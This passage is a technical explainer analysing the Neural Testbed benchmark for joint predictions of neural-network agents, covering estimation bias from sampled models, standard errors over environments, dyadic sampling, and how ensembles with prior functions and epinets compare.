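New samples also solve a problem with tuning. The published search for dropout covers ten dropout rates, three length scales (which set the strength of regularization), two depths, two layer widths and two forms of weight decay, or 240 combinations if it tries them all. The search for the plain network covers 14. Because scores are noisy, luck will raise the best of 240 scores more than the best of 14, other things being equal. A tester can remove this advantage by choosing the settings on one batch of environments and reporting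 the score on another, which takes only more computing time in a simulation.

### Too few models from the agent

Estimating the agent's probability by averaging over sampled models biases the estimated loss upward. The average of the M products is an unbiased estimate of the agent's probability, as Osband and colleagues note. The bias arises because the loss uses the logarithm of that average.

Suppose the agent's actual probability for a sequence is 0.1, which gives a loss of 2.30 nats. If the estimate is 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half, it is right on average, but the losses are 3.00 and 1.90, which average 2.45. The average loss is higher because an underestimate adds more to the loss than an equally large overestimate takes away.

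For large M, the average excess is approximately

excess loss ≈ s² / (2 × M × q²)

where q is the agent's actual probability for the sequence and s² is the variance of the products across the agent's models. A second-order expansion of the logarithm around q gives this formula. The excess shrinks in proportion to M, and it grows with the disagreement among the models.

We can solve the case of the coin with an unknown chance of heads. The agent considers every chance p equally probable, and the test sequence is ten heads. A sampled model with chance p assigns the sequence a probability of p¹⁰. The agent's actual probability q is the mean of p¹⁰, which is 1/11. The mean of the square, p²⁰, is 1/21, so the variance s² is 1/21 − 1/121. Therefore s²/q² = 121/21 − 1, or about 4.76.

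With 1,000 models, the formula gives an excess of 0.002 nats, which is negligible. With ten models it gives 0.24 nats, which is too low because the expansion is inaccurate for so few samples. Numerical integration gives 0.36 nats. On this coin the posterior agent's KL-loss at order ten is only 0.85 nats before any training, so an error of 0.36 nats could easily change a comparison.

The bias raises the estimated loss only for agents whose sampled models disagree, and these are often the agents that represent epistemic uncertainty best. A plain network's sampled models never disagree, so its estimated loss has no excess. For an ensemble with a fixed list of members, the tester can avoid the bias by averaging over all the members instead of sampling them.

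Even 1,000 models may be too few when the outcomes have little noise. At temperature 0.01, most models give each outcome a probability close to zero or one. The agent's probability for a sequence is then roughly the share of its models that predict every outcome correctly. If that share is one in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 models contains no such model 37% of the time. In those cases, the estimate depends on models that got at least one outcome wrong, and the loss can be far too high.

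Testers can check for this by doubling M. As long as the formula holds, doubling M halves the excess, so the estimated loss drops by about as much as the excess that remains.

Longer sequences make the problem much worse. For one flip each of ten unrelated coins, each equally likely to have any chance of heads from 0 to 1, s²/q² is about 17, and 1,000 models are still enough. For 100 such coins, s²/q² is about 3 trillion. Osband and colleagues say that the number of models needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the order.

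They faced this difficulty in the earlier version of their paper, which scored predictions at orders 1 and 100. To solve it, they sorted the sampled models into groups with similar predictions, using random planes to divide the space of predictions. Within each group, they averaged the models' probabilities for each outcome separately and then multiplied these averages. Their estimate was the average of these products over all groups, weighted by the number of models in each.

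With a single group, this method reduces to the product of the agent's marginal predictions, and with every model in its own group, it is the same as averaging the M products. Between these extremes, it gives steadier estimates but loses any dependence between outcomes that comes from differences among models in the same group. Osband and colleagues conjectured that the method is accurate under suitable conditions and left the proof to later work. The version published at NeurIPS in 2022 instead scores orders 1 and 10 and averages the products.

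### How many environments are enough

Ten environments with 1,000 test sequences each give 10,000 log ratios, but these are not independent, because all the sequences from one round share an environment, a training set and a trained agent. If the environment happens to be easy for the agent, all 1,000 log ratios will tend to be low.

To compute the standard error of the score, a tester should first average the log ratios within each environment, which gives J independent numbers, and then divide their standard deviation by the square root of J. This error also includes random variation in training, because a new agent is trained for each environment. A tester who uses the bootstrap, which estimates errors by repeatedly resampling the results, should resample whole environments rather than individual sequences.

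Treating log ratios from the same coin as independent can make the standard error far too small. When the fair-flip agent is tested at order ten on coins from the uniform prior, its expected log ratio is close to zero on a nearly fair coin and close to 6.93 nats on a coin that almost always lands on the same side. Across coins, the average is 1.93 nats and the standard deviation is 1.87. With ten coins and 1,000 sequences for each, the standard error is 0.59 nats. Treating all 10,000 log ratios as independent would give 0.024 nats, about 25 times too small.

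More test sequences barely reduce the standard error. In this example, cutting them from 1,000 per coin to ten would raise it only from 0.59 to 0.61, whereas using 100 coins instead of ten would lower it to 0.19. Test sequences take little compute, so running 1,000 per coin does no harm, but reducing the error substantially requires more environments, and therefore more training runs.

To compare agents, it helps to run them on the same environments and training sets and analyse the differences in their scores, because some environments are hard for every agent. In the coin example, before any training, the posterior agent beats the fair-flip agent by 1.08 nats on average. With ten coins, the standard error of that difference is 0.47, so a test would usually rank the two agents correctly but would measure the gap only roughly, even though one agent is ideal and the other has no information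 about the coins. With 100 coins, the standard error falls to 0.15.

These figures apply to coins, and random networks may vary less or more. The Testbed's overall averages draw on all 21 combinations of temperature and training size, up to 210 environments, and should be much steadier than the result for any one combination. The Testbed paper doesn't explain how Osband and colleagues computed their standard errors, so a reader can't tell whether they allowed for the shared environments. Small differences between agents at a single temperature and training size are weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

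### The code

Osband and colleagues published the Testbed as a Python library. To test a new method, a researcher writes a function that takes the training data and a description of the generator and returns a sampler, from which the library draws models. The library creates the problems, computes the scores and saves the results. It also includes the benchmark agents with their search grids, so others can rerun the published comparisons.

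The library is available but hardly maintained. In February 2026 its front page showed 81 commits and no releases, and the instructions mentioned tests only on Python 3.7, which has received no security updates since 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *google-deepmind/neural_testbed*, an automatically compiled page about the repository, shows a single commit in the most recent year it covers. It also lists TensorFlow, which the code requires, at the fixed version 2.8.0, but gives no version for JAX, which handles most of the numerical computation. A new installation may therefore combine old and new libraries that nobody has tested together.

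The lack of releases also makes it harder to match the code to a paper, because no labelled version has the original settings. In their paper on high-order predictions, Osband and colleagues added problems with 10 and 100 input dimensions to the same repository. They also set the number of training pairs to 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 per dimension, so the largest training sets have 100,000. Each combination has five random problems instead of ten, which makes its result even noisier. Anyone who reports a Testbed score should therefore state the dimension, the training sizes, the number of problems and the exact commit.

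The same update added a score based on dyadic sampling, which draws all the test inputs from two random points, because independently drawn inputs no longer distinguished the agents in high dimensions.

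## Choosing the test inputs and the length of the sequence

A joint score adds information to the scores of single predictions only if the outcome at one test input should change the prediction at another. This rarely happens when the tester draws inputs independently from a large space.

### A bag of coins

Osband and colleagues show this with a bag of M coins. Each coin's chance of heads is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so flips of one coin give no information about another. The input is the choice of coin. For every flip, the tester picks a coin at random from the full bag. The agents have no training data.

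On ten different coins, the fair-flip agent and the posterior agent make the same joint prediction, which gives every sequence of outcomes a probability of 1 in 1,024. Their predictions can differ only if some coin is flipped more than once. With 1,000 coins in the bag, this happens in 4.4% of sequences of ten flips.

Proposition 1 of the paper generalizes this. If τ is much smaller than M, the fair-flip agent's KL-loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a term of order τ³/M. The proof multiplies the probability of a repeated coin, about τ²/(2M), by the most the fair-flip agent could lose in that case, τ × log 2.

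For ten draws from 1,000 coins, this bound is 0.31 nats. The actual gap is about 0.0025 nats, because a repeated coin usually appears only twice, and knowing that two flips share a coin lowers the posterior agent's loss by only 0.057 nats on average. Both agents have a KL-loss of 1.93 nats from the true environment, rounded to two decimals. On ten flips of a single coin, the posterior agent's loss was 1.08 nats lower than the other agent's.

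Slight errors in the marginal predictions can hide such a small gap. Suppose an agent handles repeated coins perfectly but gives heads on an unseen coin a probability of 51.2% instead of 50%. It would score worse than the fair-flip agent, which doesn't recognize repeats.

Longer sequences help, but they have to be very long. With 1,000 coins, the posterior agent's KL-loss is 13% below the fair-flip agent's at order 1,000, and it falls to half the fair-flip agent's only at an order of roughly 7,500. Osband and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for the order to grow with the cube of the number of coins. By this calculation, it is enough for the order to grow in proportion to the number of coins, because the relative gap between the agents depends on how often each coin comes up.

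Even proportional growth soon becomes impractical. If each input has D coordinates, each divided into ten intervals, and the environment behaves independently in every resulting cell, there are 10^D separate "coins". Real environments are usually smoother, so one outcome also gives information about nearby inputs, but randomly drawn inputs in many dimensions are rarely close together.

### Repeating inputs on purpose

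The alternative is to make the test inputs repeat. In *polyadic sampling*, the tester draws κ *anchor points* from the usual input distribution, then picks each of the τ test inputs at random from these anchors. The environment produces a new outcome each time, even when an anchor repeats. This is harder to do outside a simulation because most real datasets have only one label per input. If κ is smaller than τ, at least one input must repeat. As κ grows without limit, the score approaches the ordinary score with independent inputs.

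The simplest choice is one anchor, which Osband and colleagues call monadic sampling. For the bag of coins, this means flipping a single coin τ times. Their Proposition 2 shows that this isn't enough. A one-coin agent ignores the input and treats all flips as flips of the same coin, with every chance of heads equally probable. When the test uses only one coin, this agent's predictions match the posterior agent's exactly, so it gets the best possible score at every order. But it would be useless for choosing between coins, because it always predicts the same chance of heads for all of them.

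With two anchors, or *dyadic sampling*, the test can also catch this mistake. At order ten, each anchor comes up at least twice in 98% of sequences, so nearly every sequence tests whether the agent connects flips of the same coin and whether it treats different coins separately. The table gives the KL-loss from the true environment, in nats, for ten flips from a bag of 1,000 coins.

| Test inputs | Fair-flip agent | One-coin agent | Posterior agent |
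|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent draws | 1.93 | 2.45 | 1.93 |
| One anchor | 1.93 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Two anchors | 1.93 | 1.67 | 1.17 |

Only the last row separates all three agents. With independent draws, the one-coin agent scores worse because it connects unrelated coins, but the posterior agent gains almost nothing from connecting flips of the same coin.

The fair-flip agent scores the same in every row because each test input, taken alone, still comes from the usual distribution.

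The one-coin agent beats the fair-flip agent in the last row, although neither can help choose between coins. About half of the pairs of flips in a dyadic sequence share a coin, and the one-coin agent is right about those pairs. An agent that treats too many inputs as related can therefore get a dyadic score between those of a plain network and the posterior agent, so it helps to compare the score with one from independent inputs.

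### How long a dyadic sequence should be

At order ten, each anchor comes up five times on average. Since τ flips of a coin determine the first τ moments of the belief about its chance of heads, a dyadic test at this order covers about five moments at each anchor and the relationship between the two anchors. A longer sequence would reveal finer errors.

It would also be computationally feasible. The number of models the tester must draw from the agent depends on s²/q², the relative variance of the probabilities that those models give to the sequence. This ratio was about 3 trillion for one flip each of 100 unrelated coins. For 50 flips each of two unrelated coins, it ranges from about 16, if both coins land heads half the time, to about 660, if each always lands on the same side. With 10,000 models, this variance would raise the estimated loss by at most about 0.03 nats. Osband and colleagues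 nevertheless use order ten in their dyadic tests.

### The logistic-regression experiment

In the bag of coins, the outcomes for one input give no information about other inputs. Osband and colleagues therefore also tried logistic regression, where every outcome is informative about every later one. The environment φ and each input x are vectors of D numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The probability that the outcome is 1 depends on φᵀx through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

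They compared three agents, again without training data. The *uniform* agent gives every outcome a probability of 1/2. The *prior* agent draws φ from the correct prior and is ideal here. The *marginal* agent draws a single number λ from a standard normal distribution and uses λ times the length of x in place of φᵀx. Its predictions are correct at any one input, including joint predictions for repeated outcomes there, but it wrongly makes the outcome probabilities at different inputs rise and fall together.

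With ten independent inputs, the test could not distinguish the uniform agent from the prior agent in more than 100 dimensions. With one anchor, it could not distinguish the marginal agent from the prior agent. With dyadic sampling, the test ranked the prior agent first in every dimension tested.

The published formula multiplies φᵀx by a "temperature" of 0.01, which would make every outcome close to a fair coin flip. But the paper describes the setting as having a high signal-to-noise ratio, and the Testbed divides by the temperature. The dyadic results are also consistent only with division. If φᵀx were multiplied by the temperature, the prior agent's KL-loss in 100 dimensions would be within 1% of the uniform agent's, even with dyadic sampling, whereas the paper reports that they differ by at least a factor of two at order ten.

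Under division, there is very little noise, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the sign of φᵀx. The scores are easy to approximate by ignoring the remaining noise. The uniform agent loses 6.93 nats on ten outcomes. In 100 dimensions, random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the sign at one input gives little information about the sign at another. On ten independent inputs, the prior agent therefore loses only about 0.09 nats less than the uniform agent. With two anchors, the prior agent has only two signs to guess and loses 1.39 nats.

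Osband and colleagues also tried much longer sequences of independent inputs. They report that in five or more dimensions, even 10,000 inputs did not separate the prior agent from the uniform agent by a factor of two. This is surprising because 10,000 nearly noiseless examples should be plenty for learning five numbers.

Thirty-three independent inputs should already be enough to make the uniform agent's expected loss at least twice the prior agent's. Without noise, each environment divides the inputs by a plane through the origin, labeling those on one side one and those on the other zero. In five dimensions, such planes can label 33 inputs in at most 82,898 ways. The prior agent's expected loss is therefore at most the logarithm of that number, 11.3 nats, while the uniform agent's is 22.9 nats.

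The likely explanation is that the tester drew too few models. Osband and colleagues used 10,000 models from each agent and report that this gave reasonable estimates in all dimensions. But in five dimensions, even the best of 10,000 random planes will typically mislabel about 5% of the inputs, and each mistake adds around 20 nats to the loss. Over 10,000 inputs, this adds up to more than the uniform agent's entire loss. In four dimensions, the same rough calculation gives a separation of about a factor of three, which agrees with the reported threshold. But this doesn't explain why, according to the paper's appendix, the ratio of the two losses falls with the order in every dimension. With this few models, it should eventually rise in the higher ones.

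If this explanation is right, long independent sequences do contain the information needed to tell the agents apart in logistic regression. By the same counting argument, about nine inputs per dimension are enough. But the tester can't compute the score, because the number of models required grows exponentially. That is a good practical reason to use dyadic sampling, but it is weaker than the claim that the order itself must grow exponentially with the dimension, which is true of a grid of unrelated coins.

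### Whether pairs are enough

The argument for stopping at two anchors comes from Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Suppose the true posterior and the agent's beliefs are both Gaussian processes on the same finite set of inputs, with the same observation noise. If τ is large, a dyadic test compares the two distributions over the function's values at a random pair of inputs. If the score is perfect, all the means and pairwise covariances agree. These completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so the agent's beliefs must match the true posterior across the whole set of inputs.

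This argument works for exact agreement, but small errors in pairs can add up. Take 101 unknown quantities, each with mean 0 and variance 1, that are certain to sum to zero. By symmetry, any two of them have a correlation of −0.01. An agent that treats them as independent is wrong by only 0.00005 nats about the values of any pair. Yet its standard deviation for the sum is about 10, when the correct value is 0.

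Outside Gaussian processes, a perfect dyadic score doesn't guarantee that an agent's beliefs about larger sets of inputs are even approximately correct. Osband and colleagues argue that for most problems an agent that is right about pairs will also be right about triples, but they acknowledge that someone could design agents that do very well on dyadic tests and very poorly on long sequences of independent inputs. They give no example, but it is possible to construct one with coins.

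Suppose the environment consists of ten hidden bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each non-empty group of these bits has its own coin, for a total of 1,023 coins. A coin always lands heads if its group contains an odd number of ones and always lands tails otherwise. Any two coins are independent, because knowing whether one group has an odd number of ones does not help predict whether another does. But the results of ten suitably chosen coins determine all ten bits, and therefore the results of the other 1,013 coins.

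An agent could know that each coin is one-sided but treat different coins as unrelated. With two anchors, it would make the same predictions as the posterior agent, however long the sequence. On one flip of every coin, it would lose 709 nats, while the posterior agent would lose 6.93, because even after seeing a thousand coins it would give the next one even odds.

Independent inputs expose this agent quickly. On 20 random draws it loses about 13.7 nats on average, whereas the posterior agent can't lose more than 6.93. Neither way of choosing inputs is always better, because dyadic sampling finds errors in how an agent connects two inputs, while independent sampling can find errors that involve many inputs at once if there are enough draws and the tester can compute the score.

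The hidden-bit environment is contrived, and a smooth random network is unlikely to produce anything like it. But a prior in which several inputs jointly determine another, as in a code or a logical puzzle, could produce a similar environment. For such a prior, a tester should at least add a test with three or more anchors.

### The dispute over joint likelihood

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) had already considered and rejected joint log-likelihood, the negative of joint log-loss, in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*. They plotted joint scores against marginal scores for random batches of five test inputs, with one point for each method, and found that the joint scores were "determined almost entirely" by the marginal scores. They also noted that the inputs in a random batch are usually far apart and hence almost uncorrelated.

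They worked on regression, where the outcome is the value of an unknown function plus Gaussian noise. They proposed three ways to test whether a model gets the *posterior predictive correlations* right. These are the correlations between the function's values at different inputs, given the training data.

The most direct measure is the *metacorrelation*. The tester computes both the true posterior correlations and the model's correlations for many pairs of inputs, then measures how strongly the two sets correlate. This requires an environment where exact inference is possible, so Wang and colleagues used synthetic data from a Gaussian process.

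The second test is a task called transductive active learning, in which the tester knows in advance where predictions will be needed. The model chooses additional points to label, favouring those whose outcomes it predicts will be most informative about the function's values at the test inputs. The tester then trains a separate prediction model, the same for every candidate, on the chosen points. On the synthetic data, models with better metacorrelations chose better points, with a correlation of 0.762 between the two measures. The drawback is that the test requires training models repeatedly.

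The third, *cross-normalized log-likelihood*, takes less computation and works on real data. The tester keeps a model's correlations but replaces its predicted means and variances with those of a reference model, then computes the joint log-likelihood. Differences in marginal predictions therefore can't affect the comparison. The tester also uses the reference model to select batches of five inputs whose values it predicts to be strongly correlated. Since the true marginals are unknown on real data, the tester uses each model in turn as the reference. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reference model's marginals are nearly right, a higher score means correlations closer to the true ones.

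Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding way to sample networks from the posterior, had the best average rank on this score across eight regression datasets. Dropout had the worst average rank of the seven methods, though it did well on marginal log-likelihood. Wang and colleagues therefore agreed with the DeepMind group that good marginal predictions can go with poor joint ones, but they disagreed about whether joint likelihood would reveal the poor joint predictions.

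Wen and colleagues replied that a low joint loss guarantees good decisions, while a low marginal loss does not. They added that the correlation metric applies only to regression, whereas log-loss also covers classification. Both points are correct, but neither contradicts what Wang and colleagues observed. Even if a low enough joint loss guarantees good decisions, models' joint losses on a particular set of test inputs can still differ mostly because of their marginals. In the Testbed paper, Osband and colleagues answered more directly with agents that had similar marginal scores and clearly different joint scores.

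Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of inputs. If five Gaussian outcomes have pairwise correlations of 0.1, as might happen in a random batch, a model that has the right means and variances but ignores the correlations has an expected joint log-likelihood only 0.04 nats below the optimum. Getting each mean wrong by half a standard deviation lowers it by about 0.6 nats, so errors in the marginals dominate. If the correlations are 0.9, ignoring them lowers the joint log-likelihood by 3.8 nats, which makes the failure easy to detect.

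The Testbed's original inputs have two dimensions, and its sequences have ten outcomes instead of five, so the inputs often lie close enough together for their outcomes to be related. In their later paper, Osband and colleagues report that independent inputs stop being informative in the Testbed above three dimensions. This is essentially Wang and colleagues' second objection, and both groups responded by testing on inputs with related outcomes.

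Tuning also contributes. The seven tuned agents in the Testbed differ by at most 0.008 nats at order one. This can account for at most 0.08 of the 0.43 nats between the best and worst scores at order ten. The same differences in joint predictions would be harder to see among models with less similar marginal predictions.

Cross-normalized likelihood removes this problem, but it scores a hybrid of two models, so its value doesn't bound the reward someone would lose by relying on either one. It can also miss false correlations between inputs that are unrelated under the reference models, because such inputs rarely appear in the same batch. Dyadic sampling scores the agent's own predictions, and its two anchors are often unrelated, so it penalizes false correlations.

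In classification, the earlier check gives a rough measure of dependence by comparing an agent's joint loss with the sum of its single-outcome losses. But the difference may be larger for an agent with poor marginal predictions than for a good one, because the first few test outcomes correct the poor agent's mistakes. The comparison is therefore fair only between agents with similar single-outcome losses.

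## What the simulated tests found

The seven agents in Osband and colleagues' Testbed paper all use small neural networks much like the ones that generate the environments, but they differ in how they turn such a network into a joint prediction. *Epistemic Neural Networks* adds an eighth agent, the epinet.

### The agents

A plain network's joint prediction is the product of its marginal predictions. A *deep ensemble* consists of up to 100 such networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

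*Dropout* switches off random units of a single network during both training and testing. *Bayes by Backprop* learns a distribution for each weight, described by a mean and a spread, instead of a single value. Sampling every weight once gives one model.

*Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling* trains one network for a very long time and adds random noise to every update, so the weights keep moving among values that fit both the data and a prior. The agent saves a copy of the network every 1,000 steps and uses several hundred copies as an ensemble. With enough computation, these copies should approximate draws from the exact posterior.

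Each member of an *ensemble with prior functions* sums the outputs of two networks, one fixed and random and the other trainable. Training adjusts only the trainable network so that the sum fits the data. A *hypermodel* computes a network's weights from a short list of random numbers, so each new list gives a new model. It also includes a fixed random part.

The *epinet* is a small network that a designer can add to any conventional network, called the base. It takes in the input x, the base network's last hidden layer and a random vector z, called the index. In the Testbed version, z consists of eight numbers from a standard normal distribution. The combined output is

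output(x, z) = base(x) + learned(x, z) + α × fixed(x, z)

The fixed part is made of eight tiny random networks, weighted by the eight entries of z, and α sets the strength of this part. Each value of z gives one model, so the tester uses the same z for all τ inputs in a sequence. If the output for an input changes a lot with z, the agent is uncertain about that input.

Drawing many models takes little compute because the base network doesn't depend on z and has to run only once per input. For two-dimensional inputs, the base network has 2,802 parameters and the epinet adds 1,867, while an ensemble of 100 base networks has 280,200.

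The epinet learns from ordinary log-loss on single outcomes, averaged over random values of z. This produces useful joint predictions because the epinet's fixed part gives each z a different function to start from, and training makes these functions agree only where there are data. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of the epinet converges to the exact posterior as the index gets longer. In that version, training also adds random noise to the labels, drawn separately for each z.

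### The scores

The table gives the published KL-losses from the true environment, in nats, averaged over all temperatures and training sizes. The last column gives the number of combinations of settings in each agent's search grid.

| Agent | Order one | Order ten | Ratio | Settings in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.129 | 1.367 | 10.6 | 14 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 | 10.6 | 70 |
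| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 | 10.5 | 240 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 | 10.7 | 1,728 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 | 8.5 | 480 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 | 7.9 | 150 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 | 7.8 | 24 |

For an agent with independent predictions, the ratio should be ten, apart from noise. The plain network's ratio is 10.6, and the ratios for the deep ensemble, dropout and Bayes by Backprop are all within 0.1 of that. These three methods were designed to represent uncertainty about the network, yet their joint predictions score no better than a product of marginal predictions. Osband and colleagues also found that larger ensembles work better, but beyond ten members the improvement was within the margin of error.

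The other three agents have clearly lower ratios. To estimate how much dependence each one captured, we multiply its order-one loss by the plain network's ratio and subtract its actual order-ten loss. This gives 0.27 nats for the hypermodel and 0.35 nats for both Langevin sampling and the ensemble with prior functions.

Langevin sampling has the best score, but it doesn't seem to handle dependence better than the ensemble with prior functions. Its order-ten loss is 0.068 nats lower than the ensemble's, which is about ten times its advantage of 0.007 nats at order one. The order-one advantage may be noise, since Osband and colleagues report that no agent was significantly better than the plain network at that order. Langevin sampling also took orders of magnitude more computation than the competing methods.

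Osband and colleagues later tested the epinet on the version of the Testbed with 2, 10 and 100 input dimensions, using dyadic sampling. They published the scores only as a graph. All the agents had similar marginal scores, but the epinet's joint score was much better than that of a deep ensemble with 100 members. The epinet also compared well with the ensemble with prior functions and used less computation.

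### What prior functions do

The deep ensemble and the ensemble with prior functions are the most informative pair to compare because they are nearly the same agent. The second adds prior functions and could also use bootstrapping, which trains each member on a randomly reweighted copy of the data. The two agents' losses differ by 0.001 nats at order one and by 0.341 nats at order ten.

If all the members of an ensemble are trained on the same data with the same loss, their predictions may differ very little. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) shows this with linear regression. The regularized loss has a single minimum, so every member ends up with the same coefficients wherever it starts. The ensemble then makes the same predictions as one model, even with very little data.

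Suppose the agent has to estimate one unknown number, which has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation is that number plus noise of variance 1. After T observations, the exact posterior variance is 1/(T + 1).

In an ensemble without prior functions, every member gives the same estimate. With prior functions, each member draws its own random guess from the prior, and training balances fitting the data against staying close to that guess. The member's estimate is then

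(sum of the observations + the member's guess) / (T + 1)

The guesses have variance 1, so the estimates have variance 1/(T + 1)². This is correct before any data arrive but shrinks too fast afterwards. Adding fresh noise of variance 1 to each observation, separately for each member, corrects this. This form of bootstrapping raises the variance of the numerator to T + 1, so the variance of the estimates becomes exactly 1/(T + 1). The table gives the variance for a very large ensemble.

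| Observations | Exact posterior | No prior functions | Prior functions | Prior functions and noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Dwaracherla and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression with any number of coefficients. Without noisy labels, prior functions can still give the right variance here if the guesses have variance T + 1 instead of 1. The best *prior scale* (the size of the random functions) therefore depends on the amount of data, and the designer has to tune it.

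A single scale can't always suit every coefficient, though. Suppose a problem has two unknown coefficients and ten observations, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 for one coefficient and 10 for the other. The guesses for the first would need about 2 times the prior variance, and those for the second about 101 times. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a lower bound which implies that, if the ensemble's average estimates are correct, any single scale leaves it at least 1.29 nats from the exact posterior.

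The Testbed showed the same pattern. Bootstrapping added nothing when the prior scale was tuned for each problem. Changing a quarter of the training labels that were 1 to 0 made the noise uneven, and bootstrapping then significantly improved joint predictions but not marginal ones.

In the Testbed, random starting weights produce too little variety among ensemble members, even though neural networks have no single best solution and members can end up different. Osband and colleagues plotted the predictions of several members from each kind of ensemble on the same problem. The average predictions were mostly alike across the ensembles, which fits their similar marginal scores. The deep ensemble's members also looked like one another, while members with prior functions had visibly different boundaries between the classes.

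Part of the reason may be the small scale of an untrained network's outputs. At temperature 0.01, a difference of 0.1 between the environment's two outputs makes one class almost certain, but an untrained ensemble member with the same outputs gives that class a probability of only 0.52. Where there are no data to change this, every member gives any sequence of ten labels a joint probability of about 1 in 1,024. The Testbed paper scales its prior functions by 3 divided by the square root of the temperature, which is 30 here. The same difference then gives a probability of 0.95, so members can disagree strongly. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, can't remove this disagreement because the prior functions stay fixed.

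### Little data and many dimensions

Osband and colleagues note in their paper on high-order predictions that, in two dimensions, prior functions make a significant difference only with 30 or fewer training pairs. Four of the seven training sizes are in that range. If the whole difference between the two ensembles came from those four sizes, it would average about 0.6 nats across them. The difference also grows with the order of the prediction.

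With more data, the members of both ensembles have to agree on almost all test inputs, and the exact posterior has little uncertainty left. An ensemble without prior functions then estimates uncertainty almost correctly, even though it would have been badly overconfident with less data.

How much data counts as "little" depends on the input dimension. A hundred random points cover the relevant part of a plane fairly well, but in 100 dimensions they provide only one point per dimension. Osband and colleagues found that prior functions gave a significant advantage up to a training set size that grew with the dimension.

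At dimension 100, whether this advantage is visible depends on how the test inputs are chosen. With ten independent inputs, the order-ten scores showed no significant differences between agents beyond those in the marginal scores. With dyadic sampling, the differences were very large, and the agents ranked in the same order as on independent inputs in two dimensions. Some agents also made better marginal predictions than the plain network, which none did in two dimensions.

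An agent can improve its score on a dyadic test by treating too many inputs as related, like the one-coin agent in the previous section. The scores on independent inputs are some evidence that the agents tested here did not do this. Strong false connections would have raised the loss on those inputs, but no agent did significantly worse on them than expected from its marginal predictions.

The 100-dimensional results are also slightly more favorable to deep ensembles. When Dwaracherla and colleagues chose the best settings for each problem, the deep ensemble had a somewhat better joint score than the plain network, and adding prior functions improved the score much more. None of the ensembles was distinguishable from the plain network on marginal predictions. At temperature 0.01 with small training sets, the ensemble without prior functions did little better than an agent that always gives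 each class a probability of one half.

### Other kinds of random network

Osband and colleagues tested how much the choice of ReLU networks with 50 units per layer mattered. They generated two-dimensional environments with seven activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's input into its output) and five widths, from 5 to 100 units. They retrained the agents on each kind of environment with the settings they had chosen for the original one, then computed how strongly the agents' scores on one kind correlated with their scores on another.

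Correlations for joint predictions were very high across a wide range of environments. Marginal scores correlated well between similar environments, such as those with ReLU and leaky ReLU units, but some correlations between dissimilar environments were negative. The original order-one losses span only 0.008 nats, so noise or a slight change in the environment can reorder the agents and produce negative correlations.

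The high correlations for joint scores call for similar caution. In the original results, four agents have order-ten losses near 1.36 and three have losses near 1.02. This split accounts for 94% of the variance among the seven scores. If another environment preserved the split but gave every agent within a group the same score, the correlation with the original results would still be 0.97. The test therefore supports the split into two groups, but not any particular ranking within them.

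It also covers a narrow range of environments, all of them random networks with two hidden layers and normally distributed inputs. The results may not carry over to environments with a very different structure, such as decision trees or the hidden-bit puzzle from the previous section.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The agent with the second-best score had an advantage because its prior functions came from the same generator as the environments. In practice, nobody has access to such a generator.

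Other agents did well with priors that matched the generator less exactly. The hypermodel's prior used networks with ten units per layer, and the epinet's used only five. Langevin sampling had no prior functions, only a normal distribution over the weights. The variance of that distribution depended on the number of training pairs, unlike a fixed prior in exact Bayesian inference. Even the ensemble's prior apparently did not match exactly. The generator multiplies the network's outputs by 100, 10 and 2 at the three temperatures, while the formula for the ensemble's prior scale gives 30, 9.5 and 4.2.

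The scale has to be roughly right. For the ensemble, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that performance was not very sensitive to the scale within the correct range. For the epinet, Osband and colleagues found that too small or too large a scale made joint predictions worse, while a smaller scale improved marginal predictions. A designer who tunes only on marginal predictions could choose a scale too small for good joint predictions. Wider networks in the epinet's prior also improved the score, but beyond a certain width the improvement was slight.

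These results show that an agent doesn't need an exact copy of the generator, but all the priors still came from the same broad family of random networks. Photographs provide a stronger test because no one knows their generator. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that using small random convolutional networks as prior functions clearly improved joint predictions. When they corrupted some of the labels, prior functions without bootstrapping made almost no difference. They suspect that this kind of prior doesn't work with such labels. But they also trained on all 50,000 images in that experiment, whereas the earlier result averaged over training sets as small as ten images. Prior functions help less with more data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the corrupted labels.

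The agents also benefited from a known noise level. The Testbed paper's formulas for regularization and prior scale include the temperature, which a designer would normally have to estimate. Designers could use it to set the weight decay even for the plain network, so this advantage doesn't explain why some agents did better than others. But all the agents may do worse when the noise is unknown, and those with prior functions could lose more because their prior scale also has to suit the noise.

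Dwaracherla and colleagues made the test more realistic by choosing one combination of settings for the whole Testbed. The ensemble with both prior functions and bootstrapping then had the best joint score, ahead of the one with prior functions alone. This fits the example with one unknown number, where noisy labels removed the need to adjust the scale to the amount of data. But their formulas for the settings still contained the temperature, so the test doesn't show what happens when an agent has to learn the noise level.

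Luck in tuning is unlikely to explain the split between the two groups. Osband and colleagues don't mention using new problems for the final comparison, so tuning could have favoured the agents with large search grids. But Bayes by Backprop had the worst order-ten score with 1,728 combinations, while Langevin sampling had the best with 24. Luck could still easily affect differences of 0.01 or 0.02 nats within each group.

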